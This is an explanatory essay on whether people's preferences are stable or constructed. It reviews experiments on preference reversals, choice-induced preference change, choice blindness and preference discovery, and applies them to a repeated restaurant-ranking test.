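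But noise that is equally likely to push in either direction can't reverse a preference on average. If you prefer the lottery, both percentages have to be below 50%, and if you prefer the $12, both have to be above it. This gives a test that works even if the two kinds of noise are unequal, because stable preferences allow the percentages to differ but not to fall on opposite sides of 50%.

Experiments usually report percentages for a group, and applying the test to a group also requires assuming that people's preferences are distributed symmetrically and that the noise doesn't depend on what a person prefers. To see why symmetry matters, suppose 60% of a group slightly prefer the safe option and 40% strongly prefer the risky one. Those who slightly prefer the safe option choose it 60% of the time and value it higher 90% of the time. Those who strongly prefer the risky option choose the safe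 one 10% of the time and almost never value it higher. Across the group, the safe option is chosen 40% of the time but valued higher 54% of the time, so the two percentages fall on opposite sides of 50% even though everyone's preferences are stable.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied the test to 323 earlier experiments, nearly all on preference reversals, and to 424 newer ones in which the same people made choices and gave valuations.

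| Result | Earlier experiments | Newer experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe option more popular in choices than in valuations | 72% | 80% |
| Significantly more popular | 56% | 56% |
| Percentages on opposite sides of one half | 45% | 23% |
| Clearly enough to reject stable preferences | 20% | 12% |

More than half of the experiments are evidence against stable preferences by the older standard, but only 20% and 12% are by the new test. That is still more than the about 5% you would expect by chance if preferences were stable and the assumptions were correct, but the classic evidence now looks much weaker.

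The test can miss instability, though, because it uses only two percentages from each experiment. The newer data also link each person's valuation to their choice. With these links, and assuming that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues could compare the average preference in choices with the average in valuations. They rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groupings of the data, each with about 815 people.

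Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groupings and less cautious in the rest, which doesn't fit the traditional pattern. They tended to be more cautious when people compared a guaranteed sum with a lottery with two possible outcomes, and less cautious when the lottery had three.

It is hard to know how much the 80% shows. The test could reject stable preferences because preferences depend on the question, or because the distributions aren't normal, and the valuations were somewhat lopsided. The safest reading is probably that many of the old reversals could be noise, but choosing and pricing still don't seem to measure quite the same thing.

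This objection applies less to the restaurant result, which compares choices with other choices and so doesn't depend on whether valuations are less noisy. The result also passes a similar test, because the share of people who chose the restaurant they had judged better fell below one half.

### Why two matching lists can hide a constructed preference

In all these experiments, researchers learned something by changing the question or the setting. The repeated-list test keeps both the same, so anything irrelevant that affects the first list is likely to affect the second in the same way.

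The wine experiment illustrates how order could affect whether people repeat a choice. Suppose someone tastes two identical wines on two occasions and each time has a 70% chance of preferring the first. They would name the same glass twice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if the order stayed the same, and 42% of the time if the glasses were swapped on the second occasion. With a 90% chance of preferring the first, the figures would be 82% and 18%.

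An agreement rate of 82% looks like a real preference. Thurstone's model would put the gap between the two wines at 1.8 times the standard deviation of the noise, even though the true gap is zero. Asking a third time wouldn't help, because Heise's method counts any influence that is the same on every occasion as part of the stable true value. The social security experiment has the same problem, because a student's number never changes. If you repeated the procedure a year later, the digits would push that student's prices in the same direction.

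*Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) lists other things that have changed the preferences people report, including the instructions, the visual background, the people around them and the other options on offer. Most of these would be much the same for both restaurant lists.

A better version of the test would randomly split people into two groups. One group would do the same task twice. The other would have something irrelevant changed the second time, such as the order in which the restaurants are listed. If people report a stored ranking with some noise, both groups should agree with their earlier answers equally often. If the second group agrees less often, the difference roughly measures how much of the apparent stability came from keeping the setting the same.

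The change has to be something that shouldn't matter, unlike the weather, which can give people good reasons to want different food. The two-week or four-week gap also complicates the comparison, because a preference constructed the first time may have partly faded by the second. If the two groups turned out the same, it would show only that this change made no difference, and another one still might.

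## Ranking, choosing and ranking again

Keeping the setting the same can make repeated lists agree, but writing the first list may also have this effect. To write it, people decide many times that one restaurant is better than another, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s that such decisions change what people like.

### Brehm's experiment

The evidence began with an experiment that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1956. In the usual version, people rank or rate a set of items, choose between two they placed close together, and then rank or rate the whole set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Psychologists call this effect "spreading" and the design the "free-choice experiment".

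The spread is the number of places the chosen item rises plus the number the rejected item falls. Suppose you rank fifteen restaurants, with a trattoria seventh and a bistro ninth, and then choose the trattoria over the bistro. If the trattoria is sixth in your second ranking and the bistro is tenth, the spread is 1 + 1 = 2.

The usual explanation, as Lee and Holyoak (2023) note, is cognitive dissonance, a theory Leon Festinger set out in 1957. If you choose the trattoria, you give up the bistro's good points and accept the trattoria's bad ones. Knowing this is uncomfortable because it conflicts with your choice, so you come to like the trattoria more and the bistro less. The theory predicts more spreading after a difficult choice than after an easy one, and researchers usually found this.

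In 1967, Daryl Bem proposed a simpler explanation, called self-perception. People often don't know exactly what they like, so they work it out from what they do. You notice that you picked the trattoria and conclude, without feeling any discomfort, that you must prefer it.

On either account, a choice partly creates the preference that it seems to express.

### Spreading when nobody's tastes change

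For about fifty years, few researchers asked how much spreading to expect from people whose tastes stay the same. They should expect some, because ratings are noisy.

Suppose 100 people each rate a trattoria and a bistro at 7 out of 10, but their ratings are somewhat noisy. Fifty have a true liking of 8 for the trattoria and 6 for the bistro, and the other fifty have the reverse. When they choose, 80% pick the restaurant they truly like better.

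So the chosen restaurant has a true value of 8 for 80 people and 6 for the other 20, an average of 7.6. The average for the rejected restaurant is 6.4. If everyone now rates both places again, with fresh noise that averages out to zero, this is the result:

| | First rating | Second rating | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen restaurant | 7.0 | 7.6 | +0.6 |
| Rejected restaurant | 7.0 | 6.4 | −0.6 |

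The spread is 1.2 points, although choosing had no effect on anyone. The choices only showed which restaurant each person had underrated the first time.

Chen and Risen proved this objection mathematically in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. They showed that if people's rankings and choices both partly reflect their preferences, and the rankings contain some noise, the experiment should produce spreading even when preferences are perfectly stable.

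Suppose a group of people all rank the trattoria two places above the bistro, then choose between them and rank them again. If their tastes don't change, the average gap should still be two places. But those who choose the trattoria probably like it more, relative to the bistro, than those who choose the bistro do. So in the second ranking their gap will average more than two places, and the gap for those who choose the bistro will average less than two. In both groups, the chosen restaurant gains on the rejected one even though no one's tastes have changed.

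The step about the average gap is most likely to hold when the two items start close together, because a large gap in a noisy ranking tends to shrink when the items are ranked again. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the whole experiment with fixed preferences and found clear spreading after choices between equally rated items, but hardly any after easy choices. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so comparing hard choices with easy ones can't show whether dissonance is the cause.

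Chen and Risen also apply their argument to an experiment with four-year-olds. Each child chose between two of three stickers that they had seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third one. In the second choice, 37% picked the sticker they had rejected. The experimenters compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting a sticker had made the children like it less.

But 50% is the wrong comparison. Call the stickers A, B and C, and suppose a child chooses A over B. Three of the six possible orders of preference have A above B: ABC, ACB and CAB. C is above B in two of those three. So if the children had slight preferences from the start and chose accordingly, only about 33% should pick B over C, which is close to what happened.

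Adding a control group that ranked twice without choosing didn't solve the problem. Researchers often dropped people who had chosen their lower-ranked item, about a quarter of the choosing group. They couldn't drop the equivalent people from the control group, because nobody knew who would have chosen their lower-ranked item.

### Putting the choice last

Chen and Risen addressed this by having the control group make the same choice after the second ranking, so the choice can't have caused any spreading between that group's two rankings.

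In the first experiment, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before the second ranking and half made it afterwards. They also made eleven other choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they picked, so they had little reason to justify any single choice. In the second experiment, 100 students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints, knowing that they would get the one they picked.

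| | Average spread, choice between the rankings | Average spread, choice after both rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Students who had not yet chosen showed a good deal of spreading in both experiments. In the first, the two groups didn't differ significantly. In the second, they differed by one place, which was marginally significant (p = 0.06). If we take these differences at face value, choosing produced about a fifth of the spread in the first experiment and half in the second.

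The control group in the first experiment is also one of the closest things to a repeated-list test with almost no delay. In a single session, these 40 students ranked fifteen prints, made only a few choices between other prints, and then ranked the same fifteen again. Their two rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.86, and no student gave the same ranking twice.

Chen and Risen argue that these differences can't all be real changes of preference, because the first ranking still helped to predict the final choice after they accounted for the second. Their own counts don't seem to support this. Thirty-one students kept the seventh-ranked print above the ninth in the second ranking, and 28 of them (90%) chose it. The other nine reversed the order, and eight of them (89%) chose in line with the new order. So the students followed their latest ranking about equally often whether or not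 it agreed with the first.

If their preferences had been fixed and both rankings equally noisy, only about half of those nine should have followed the second ranking, because two contradictory rankings would roughly cancel out. Perhaps their preferences had drifted, or they remembered their second ranking and stuck to it. With only nine people, the result could also be luck. None of these explanations supports the original experiment's conclusion, since the spreading still came before the choice.

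### Choosing without seeing the options

A blind choice can't reveal a person's tastes because it doesn't depend on them. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, had young children and capuchin monkeys make blind choices, and the subjects' preferences still changed afterwards.

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, ran a similar experiment with adults. Twenty-one people rated 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be to visit each one. The researchers then told them that two destinations would flash on the left and right of a screen, too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to pick a side, but only strings of symbols appeared. After each choice, the screen showed two destinations, usually ones the person had rated equally, and marked the one on the chosen side.

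When people rated the destinations again, their ratings rose for those they believed they had chosen and stayed the same for those they believed they had rejected. In two other groups, a computer openly made the choice, and ratings did not change significantly for either the selected or the rejected destinations.

The effect was fairly weak, and the difference between the changes for chosen and rejected destinations was only marginally significant. In an Association for Psychological Science press release, published on Medical Xpress as *Current decisions shape your future preferences* (2010), Sharot said the effect was much smaller than that of ordinary choices. This fits Chen and Risen's objection, because the spread after an ordinary choice also includes the preferences people had beforehand. But part of the gap could also arise because people can't compare the options in a blind choice,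 and comparing them may help change their minds.

### Defending a choice you didn't make

Another approach is to let people choose normally and then mislead them about what they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but for three of the pairs used a card trick to hand over the face they had rejected.

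Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even counting those who said only at the end that something had seemed odd. The rest of the time, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers call this choice blindness.

Later in the session, participants chose again from the same pairs, this time without any swaps. They repeated their original choice 93% of the time when there had been no swap and 57% of the time when there had. For swaps they hadn't noticed, the figure was 44%. People may be more likely to miss a swap when they hardly care which face they get, so the 44% could exaggerate the effect. Comparing 93% with 57% avoids this problem because the 57% includes every swap, noticed or not, and the experimenter chose the swapped pairs at random.

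Participants also spent longer looking at the rejected face after a swap, which might have made it more attractive to them. To test this, the researchers openly gave other people the face they had rejected and had them look at it for ten seconds. These people repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% in a new group who experienced the card trick, so looking at the face for longer doesn't explain the whole effect.

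Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception as the explanation. In separate work, they found that people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one, so those who missed it probably felt no conflict to resolve. People's later preferences seem to depend on which option they believe they chose.

Choice blindness also occurs with food. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) demonstrated it in a supermarket with the taste of jam and the smell of tea. Someone might therefore defend a restaurant they never listed if a researcher added it to a convincing copy of their list.

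### How long the change lasts and how large it is

Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, asked people to rate holiday destinations, choose between pairs of them, and rate them again, first a few minutes later and then after two and a half to three years. When people had chosen between two destinations they had rated equally, they rated the chosen one higher straight afterwards and still did years later. Their ratings of the rejected destinations did not change significantly.

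A control group let a computer choose for them and made their own choices only at the end of the study. The destinations they later chose had already risen in their second ratings, as Chen and Risen would predict, but less than in the group that chose at the start.

Only 18 of the original 39 participants returned for the later ratings, and just nine of those had made their own choices at the start. After easy choices, where one destination had begun with a higher rating, the long-term effect was reversed, and ratings fell for the chosen destinations and rose for the rejected ones. Random variation in the ratings could produce that pattern, because a destination with an unusually high first rating will tend to get a lower one later. The researchers also point out that everyone rated the destinations just after choosing, and that stating the new preference may have helped to make it last.

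Older experiments differ on how long the effect lasts. According to *When Flexibility Is Stable*, one study of books found steady spreading for half an hour. Another, on jobs, found no spreading immediately after the choice, a reversal after four minutes, spreading after fifteen, and none after ninety.

The best estimate of the effect's size comes from Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. They combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs that avoid Chen and Risen's problem. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found support for a real effect using several methods of analysis, including a Bayesian one, and no evidence of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find nothing to go unpublished.

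In a comparison of two groups, an effect of 0.40 means that a randomly picked person who chose after the first ranking and before the second would show more spreading than a randomly picked control about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect in Chen and Risen's second experiment works out at a similar 0.38. With 50 people in each group, an effect of that size would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Their experiments showed that the old evidence was flawed, but they were too small to show that choosing has no effect.

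I wouldn't treat 0.40 as settled. The studies averaged only 51 participants, and tests for publication bias can easily miss it. An earlier analysis by Izuma and Murayama, based on four studies, gave 0.26. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) argue that the evidence for an effect of choosing alone has serious shortcomings. They ran a large preregistered experiment with real incentives and found no such effect. But they studied decisions involving risk, and people may have clearer rules for those than for choosing art or holidays.

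### Eighteen cents per snack

People make many choices about food, so even a small effect from each one might add up. The snack experiment in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* gives some idea of how large that effect might be. Thirty people said how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks. Each person then chose between the snacks in 210 pairs, with every snack appearing seven times.

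People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. The researchers predicted choices better by adding a fixed amount to a snack's value each time a person chose it and subtracting the same amount each time they rejected it. The best-fitting amount averaged $0.18. If you value pretzels and crisps at $1.50 each and choose the pretzels, the value of the pretzels rises to $1.68 and the value of the crisps falls to $1.32.

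These adjustments might only correct for noise in the original prices, which is the problem Chen and Risen raised. To check, the researchers applied the same procedure to the choices in reverse order. If each snack had a fixed value that the person had misstated, the order shouldn't matter. The procedure worked better in the true order, which suggests that the values did change.

The same was true of a second set of data but not of a third, in which people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. The researchers don't know why, though they suspect the switching affected how people valued the snacks.

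Even where the values changed, choosing may not have caused the change. Someone who develops a craving for salt will pick the pretzels now and probably again a few minutes later, while the craving lasts. The researchers simulated people whose impressions of each snack drifted slowly, regardless of their choices. Chosen snacks still seemed to gain value under the procedure, which again worked better in the true order. Chen and Risen's objection therefore applies in a new form, with each choice revealing a temporary preference instead of a permanent one.

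Data from outside the laboratory have a similar weakness. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) cites a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to repeat a choice the more often they had already repeated it. Buying the same coffee every week might make people like it more, but people who already like a coffee a lot are also more likely to keep buying it.

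Hornsby and Love's own experiments suggest that making a choice can also change people's preferences about other things. In one, people chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. They were then more likely to agree with a political view that their candidate turned out to hold, whether traditionally left-wing or right-wing. If this applies to restaurants, putting one noodle shop at the top of your list might make you like noodle shops in general a little more.

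### What the first list does to the second

If choosing changes preferences, some of the agreement between two restaurant lists may come from having written the first one. Thurstone's noise model gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that putting A above B in the first list makes you like A more and B less, each by 0.2 standard deviations of the noise. I chose 0.2 only to illustrate the effect.

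| True gap before the first list | Lists agree if writing has no effect | Lists agree if writing has this effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 61% |
| 1 standard deviation | 64% | 72% |
| 2 standard deviations | 86% | 89% |

The biggest increase is for restaurants that were tied at the start, whose first order was random. Writing that order down turns some of it into a real preference. The second list then accurately reports what you like in week 5, but not what you liked before you wrote the first list. If the first order was a mistake, you are also more likely to repeat it.

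The free-choice experiments don't measure this effect directly. Everyone in Chen and Risen's experiments, including the control group, ranked the prints at the start, so comparing the groups shows the effect of an extra choice but not of the first ranking. Ranking many restaurants in a list, without comparing each pair directly, may also have less effect than deliberately choosing between two. Still, Johansson and colleagues conclude that "every preference we measure might change as an outcome of us measuring it".

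What you do in the four weeks between the lists also affects the second list. If writing the first list reminds you how much you like the trattoria, you may go there in week 2. That visit is another choice in its favour and makes the trattoria easier to remember in week 5. But you also learn from the meal, and a disappointing dinner could easily outweigh any effect of having chosen the place.

Most of the evidence comes from options that people never tried, such as holidays they didn't take. Sharot and colleagues mention a follow-up study of business graduates in which experience of the job they chose reduced their inflated opinion of it, but their lower opinion of the jobs they rejected persisted. The same could happen with restaurants. Eating at the trattoria keeps your opinion of it realistic, but if you stop going to the bistro because you ranked it lower, you never find out whether you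 misjudged it. The bistro would then stay below the trattoria on every later list, and the lists would look consistent.

A version of the card trick could test whether the first list shapes the second. A researcher would collect people's first lists and return typed copies, some with two neighbouring restaurants swapped. Everyone would explain a few of their rankings, including those two, and write a new list from memory four weeks later. If people report a stored ranking, the false copy should make no difference. If they rely partly on what they believe they said before, those who defended the swapped order should be more likely to repeat that order in their new list.

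## How long constructed preferences last, and when they settle

If people partly construct their preferences while comparing options, the results of the repeated-list test depend on how long those preferences last. A preference that fades within an hour will not affect a list written four weeks later. But if a preference grows stronger with every choice, an experienced diner's lists could be almost identical, as if they came from a stored ranking.

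### Rating a cubicle before and after choosing a job

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, measured how quickly constructed preferences fade. They asked 28 students in Los Angeles to imagine looking for a job and to rate job features, such as working in a cubicle, from -5 (highly undesirable) to +5 (highly desirable). A few minutes later, the students chose between two offers. Bonnie's Best paid $800 above the industry average of $40,000 and gave generous holidays, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. Splendor had a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 below average and gave minimal holidays. The students rated the features again right after choosing and a week later.

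Another 82 students did the same with a much shorter delay. They chose between two employers, Bonnie's Best and Splendor, then between two more, Grand Value and Zacks. Ten minutes later, they rated all the features again.

The table shows how strongly the ratings favoured the offer each student chose. A score of zero would mean that the features of the two offers balanced out.

| Choice | Before seeing the offers | Straight after choosing | After the delay |
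| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonnie's Best or Splendor, one-week delay | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Bonnie's Best or Splendor, delay of about 15 minutes | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Grand Value or Zacks, 10-minute delay | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

In each case, the features of the chosen offer looked better after the choice than before it, and those of the rejected offer looked worse. This shift had disappeared after a week. For Grand Value and Zacks, about three-quarters of it had disappeared within ten minutes.

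The middle row fits less well. Simon and colleagues stress that three of the four groups of choosers in the short-delay experiment had returned to their original level. The exception was the students who chose Bonnie's Best, but they made up 63% of the people facing that choice. On average, about 90% of the shift remained at the end. The researchers have no clear explanation but note that the shift had disappeared after a week in the other experiment. But that experiment had only 28 people, so it seems safer to conclude that these shifts fade within days than that they fade within minutes.

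The students also rated how important pay, holidays, office and commute were to them, from 0 to 8. In the one-week experiment, the features that favoured the chosen job and those that counted against it both averaged 5.7 before the choice. After the choice they averaged 5.9 and 4.6. A week later the averages were 5.2 and 4.8, so most of the gap had closed.

The wording of the questions may have affected the results. The questionnaire named the employer straight after the choice ("At Bonnie's Best, you will be given a medium sized cubicle"), but not before the choice or after the delay. Some students may have rated the cubicle less harshly because the named job also paid well, and that effect would disappear once the name was removed. But the students who chose Bonnie's Best in the short-delay experiment kept their new ratings even without the name, so wording can't fully explain the results.

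Passing moods could also have contributed, as with the snack choices. A student who happened to care more about money that afternoon would be more likely both to choose Bonnie's Best and to rate its salary highly.

### Why the shift might fade

Simon and colleagues explain the shift as constraint satisfaction, a process in which the mind adjusts many connected judgements until they fit together. Their model is a network with a node for each job and each feature, and links between the features and the jobs. Each node has an activation, which is its current strength. Attractive features raise the activation of a job, and a job that is ahead raises the activation of the features that support it.

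A made-up example shows how a small lead can grow. Suppose a person is choosing between two jobs, each with two attractive features, and one job's total score is 0.2 points higher. In each round, the leading job's features each gain a tenth of the lead and the other job's features each lose a tenth. These four changes together increase the lead by 40% a round, from 0.2 to 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1.08. By then the choice feels easy, although the person began with almost no preference.

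In this kind of model, activations are temporary, while the weights on the links last longer. Once the choice is over, nothing keeps the activations up, and the features return to roughly their old values. Simon and colleagues think this is useful, because otherwise every difficult choice would change what a person wanted in all later choices with similar features. They also suggest it as a reason people regret purchases, since people buy when the product looks best to them.

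The shifts strengthened existing preferences and didn't reverse them. In all three rows of the table, the students' average ratings already favoured the offer they later chose.

In the restaurant test, someone might rank a quiet trattoria above a noisy bistro because they briefly care more about quiet. If that concern fades, they make the second list with their original values, and two nearly tied restaurants could change order.

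Other effects of choosing may last longer. Sharot and colleagues retested a few people about three years after they had chosen between holiday destinations, and still found an effect of the choice. The two results are compatible, because you can go on liking the place you chose after you have stopped caring so much about the feature that decided it. Simon and colleagues also made the choice final by telling the students that both companies had moved out of state. They expect a preference to last longer when people keep returning to the decision, like someone who regrets buying a car every time they fill the tank. People repeatedly choose where to eat, so their restaurant preferences may also last longer.

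### Practice with difficult choices

Constructed preferences may also last when people are new to the options and have something to learn. Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of a first-time parent who is buying a pushchair and doesn't yet know whether to want a light or a heavy one. They ran three studies of how such preferences settle.

In one study, 84 students chose between annoying noises, which differed in loudness, length and the points they earned. During a warm-up of twenty trials, one group only read descriptions of the noises, and another read the descriptions and heard the noises. A third group made easy choices, between two noises that differed only in the points they earned. The last group made hard choices, in which the noise that earned more points was also louder.

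Everyone then compared ten new noises in all 45 possible pairs, hearing the one they picked each time. Afterwards, they divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they preferred each one. Hoeffler and Ariely measured stability by counting violations, or choices that contradicted these ratings. In the group who had heard noises without choosing between them, 35% of the first nine choices were violations, compared with 21% of the last nine.

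Violations declined significantly in every group except the one that had practised on hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing trade-offs settles preferences fastest, and that this group had therefore done much of its learning in the warm-up. But the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the total number of violations didn't differ significantly between the hard-choice and easy-choice groups.

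The difference in confidence was clearer. People who had practised on easy choices expressed the strongest preferences, and those who had practised on hard ones expressed the weakest. Koriat found that confident answers were more likely to last, but this result suggests that people can also become confident because their earlier choices happened to be easy.

In another study, Hoeffler and Ariely had 182 students read about pairs of products such as bicycles and televisions, and asked half of them to choose one from each pair. All the students then rated how important each feature was and gave a range around each rating. The researchers treated a narrow range as a sign of a stable preference. The students who had chosen gave narrower ranges, but the difference was only marginally significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.055), and a two-sided test would give about 0.11. The researchers had also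 told the students to answer for the average student, so the ranges may show little about their own preferences.

In the remaining study, thirty-nine students chose a microwave oven twelve times, each time from three of the same six models, and then rated all six. Over the twelve choices, they became faster, and their ranges for the importance of price, capacity and power became narrower. They contradicted their own ratings in 60% of the first six choices and 49% of the last six. Random picks would contradict the ratings 67% of the time if no ratings were tied, so the students began close to chance.

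Some of the decline may also come from timing. The final ratings came straight after the last choice, so the students' preferences had less time to drift between the later choices and the ratings. A person whose preferences drifted at a constant speed, without ever settling, would also have fewer violations in the second half. Hoeffler and Ariely didn't test anyone again after a delay, so their studies can't show whether the preferences lasted until the next day.

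### Discovering what you already like

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott offered another explanation for why preferences settle with practice. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have coherent, stable preferences from the start but don't fully know them, so their early choices in an unfamiliar situation contain errors. With enough practice, feedback and reason to care about the result, they discover these preferences and choose accordingly.

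Under the discovered preference hypothesis, an anomaly such as a preference reversal is a mistake caused by inexperience. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, distinguish two kinds of learning that could remove it, learning how a task works and learning what one likes. A person writing a second restaurant list may have learned only how the task works, for instance that it helps to think of lunch places as well as dinner places.

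Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, describes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's objection to Plott. Kahneman thought it was a mistake to use psychology to explain only errors, as if rational choices needed no explanation. He compared this to studying visual illusions without asking how people normally see accurately. For example, people use blur as a cue to distance, which helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day but makes them overestimate distances in fog. Sugden adds that in experiments he ran with colleagues, violations of standard theory often persisted after repeated practice with real money.

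### Learning to like imaginary fruit

Even if people have preferences to discover, they may never discover all of them. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, tested this by giving people preferences to learn. In their online experiment, 646 participants spent a small budget on ten imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value for each participant, between 50 and 80 points, which counted towards their pay. At first they saw only a guess at each value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points for some people and 49 for others. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. They could also buy bread in any round, and it was always worth 65 points.

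Trying a fruit therefore meant buying less of something else. Suppose a fruit is worth 75 to you. If your guess of its value can be off by up to 25 points either way, there is a 29% chance that you will guess below 65, in which case the fruit looks worse than bread and you may never try it. If your guess can be off by up to 49 points, the chance is 39%.

| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
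| Tried every fruit | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Tried every fruit that was better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |

People's choices had become stable, but about two in five people had still missed at least one fruit that was better than bread. Most had stopped exploring, and three-quarters of them tried nothing new in the last five rounds. Lack of opportunity wasn't the main reason they missed better fruit, because people with 20 rounds had seen 98.5% of the goods on average.

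People also became too pessimistic about fruits they hadn't tried. If they guessed too high, they bought the fruit and discovered the mistake, but if they guessed too low, they didn't buy it and kept the mistaken belief. By round 20, they undervalued untried fruits by about 15 points on average.

In round 20 of this experiment, people still earned 95% of what they could have earned with full knowledge. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), the same researchers show that choices can settle without ever matching a person's true preferences. They expect people to learn less about things that are rare, expensive or initially unappealing.

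The experiment also shows that choices can be noisy even when people have no preference to construct. In 21% of all choices, people bought a fruit they had tried when another available one had a higher known value, even though the screen showed both values. Most of these errors were small.

Because the researchers assigned each person's values, the experiment shows what would happen if people had such values for real food, but not whether they do. Klein, Walsh and Zhang (2025), in *Do I Really Want to Buy This?*, make a similar assumption about real shoppers. They studied smartphone shoppers on a Central Asian website, where 59% of visits to the checkout page didn't lead to an immediate purchase, although the page contained no new information. They estimate that shoppers underestimated their own sensitivity to price by 29.8% before their first checkout and by 19% after two. The change could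 be discovery, but it could also be construction, if the prospect of paying made people care more about price than they did a minute earlier.

### When groups settle on different prices

If people are discovering preferences they already have, similar groups should end up with similar preferences. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested this with an unpleasant drink, half vinegar and half Lucozade. He divided 200 people at random into 32 small markets. Everyone tasted the drink, then said how much they would need to be paid to drink more. The middle figure became the market price, and those who had asked for less had to drink 60 ml and received that price. Each market ran six times.

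People's figures within each market moved closer together, as they would if people were learning how much they disliked the drink. But the figures in different markets moved apart, with differences between markets accounting for 17% of the variation in the first round and 57% in the last. Tufano had assigned people to markets at random, so their true preferences should have been about the same on average in every market. He concludes that people adjusted their figures towards the price that had emerged in their own market, an effect called shaping.

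The results from one market alone would have looked like people successfully discovering their preferences. *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) explains why discovering preferences and shaping them are so hard to separate. Someone who asks for too much misses a good deal and asks for less next time, which also moves their asking price towards the market price. In the study's experiment, 204 people sold lottery tickets in repeated markets. The researchers arranged some markets so that people had no such mistakes to correct, and their valuations still moved towards the market price. Later experience sometimes weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. Isoni and colleagues conclude that people probably have underlying preferences of some kind, but that irrelevant prices can have a lasting influence on them.

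A restaurant list has no market price, but ratings, queues and friends' opinions might have a similar effect.

### A newcomer and a resident of twenty years

Suppose someone who moved to a city three months ago and someone who has lived there for twenty years both take the restaurant test.

| Account | Newcomer | Resident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | The list changes after visits to new places and moves closer to the person's true ranking | The lists nearly match, but may leave out places the resident would love and has never tried |
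| Construction from scratch each time | The lists differ if the setting or recent memories differ | The same, despite twenty years of practice |
| Construction that becomes habit | The list changes, and early meals have a lasting effect on it | The lists nearly match, but different early meals would have led to a different list |

A resident is a better test than a newcomer of whether people construct their preferences from scratch. If an irrelevant detail, such as the order of names on a printed list, affects the newcomer's ranking but not the resident's, experience has made a difference. The resident may have discovered what they like or formed a habit.

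Counting the restaurants that appear on both of a person's lists could be misleading here. A newcomer who knows only twelve restaurants can't avoid repeating most of them. A resident who knows two hundred has far more to forget and many more near-ties, so their lists might share only seven names even if their preferences are firmer. It would be fairer to have each person rank the same number of places they have visited, from a printed list.

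The newcomer's early luck may matter a great deal. In the four studies in *Path dependent preferences*, people whose first experiences were good searched less and tried a narrower range of options. So a newcomer who finds an excellent noodle shop in their first week may have a stable list within months, while one who starts with three bad dinners may keep looking and get to know the city better.

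### Why a settled list doesn't reveal its origin

Pólya's urn, a standard example from probability theory, shows how closely habit can resemble a preference that was there all along. Suppose a newcomer has no preference between a trattoria and a bistro, but each dinner at one makes them more likely to return to it. A bag containing one red ball and one blue ball can model this. For each dinner, the newcomer draws a ball at random, eats at the trattoria if it is red and the bistro if it is blue, then returns the ball with another of the same colour.

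The chance that the first two dinners are both at the trattoria is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance that the first three are all there is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Over many dinners, the trattoria's share settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

In a second group, people's preferences never change. Each person has a fixed probability p of choosing the trattoria, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally common. The chance that a randomly picked person eats there twice in a row is the average of p², which is 1/3. The chance of three times in a row is the average of p³, which is 1/4. Any given sequence of dinners, however long, has the same probability in both groups, so a record of where people ate can't show which group they belong to.

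To tell them apart, you would have to change how people start. If you pay for everyone's first two dinners at the trattoria, the bag contains three red balls and one blue. The people forming habits will then choose the trattoria 75% of the time on average, while the people with fixed preferences will still average 50%.

Real discovery is harder to separate from habit, because people who are happy with the trattoria may never try the bistro. Their free dinners would then have a lasting effect even if their true preference was for the bistro. So the experiment also has to make sure everyone tries both. Tufano's experiment came close, since all participants had tasted the drink before the markets diverged.

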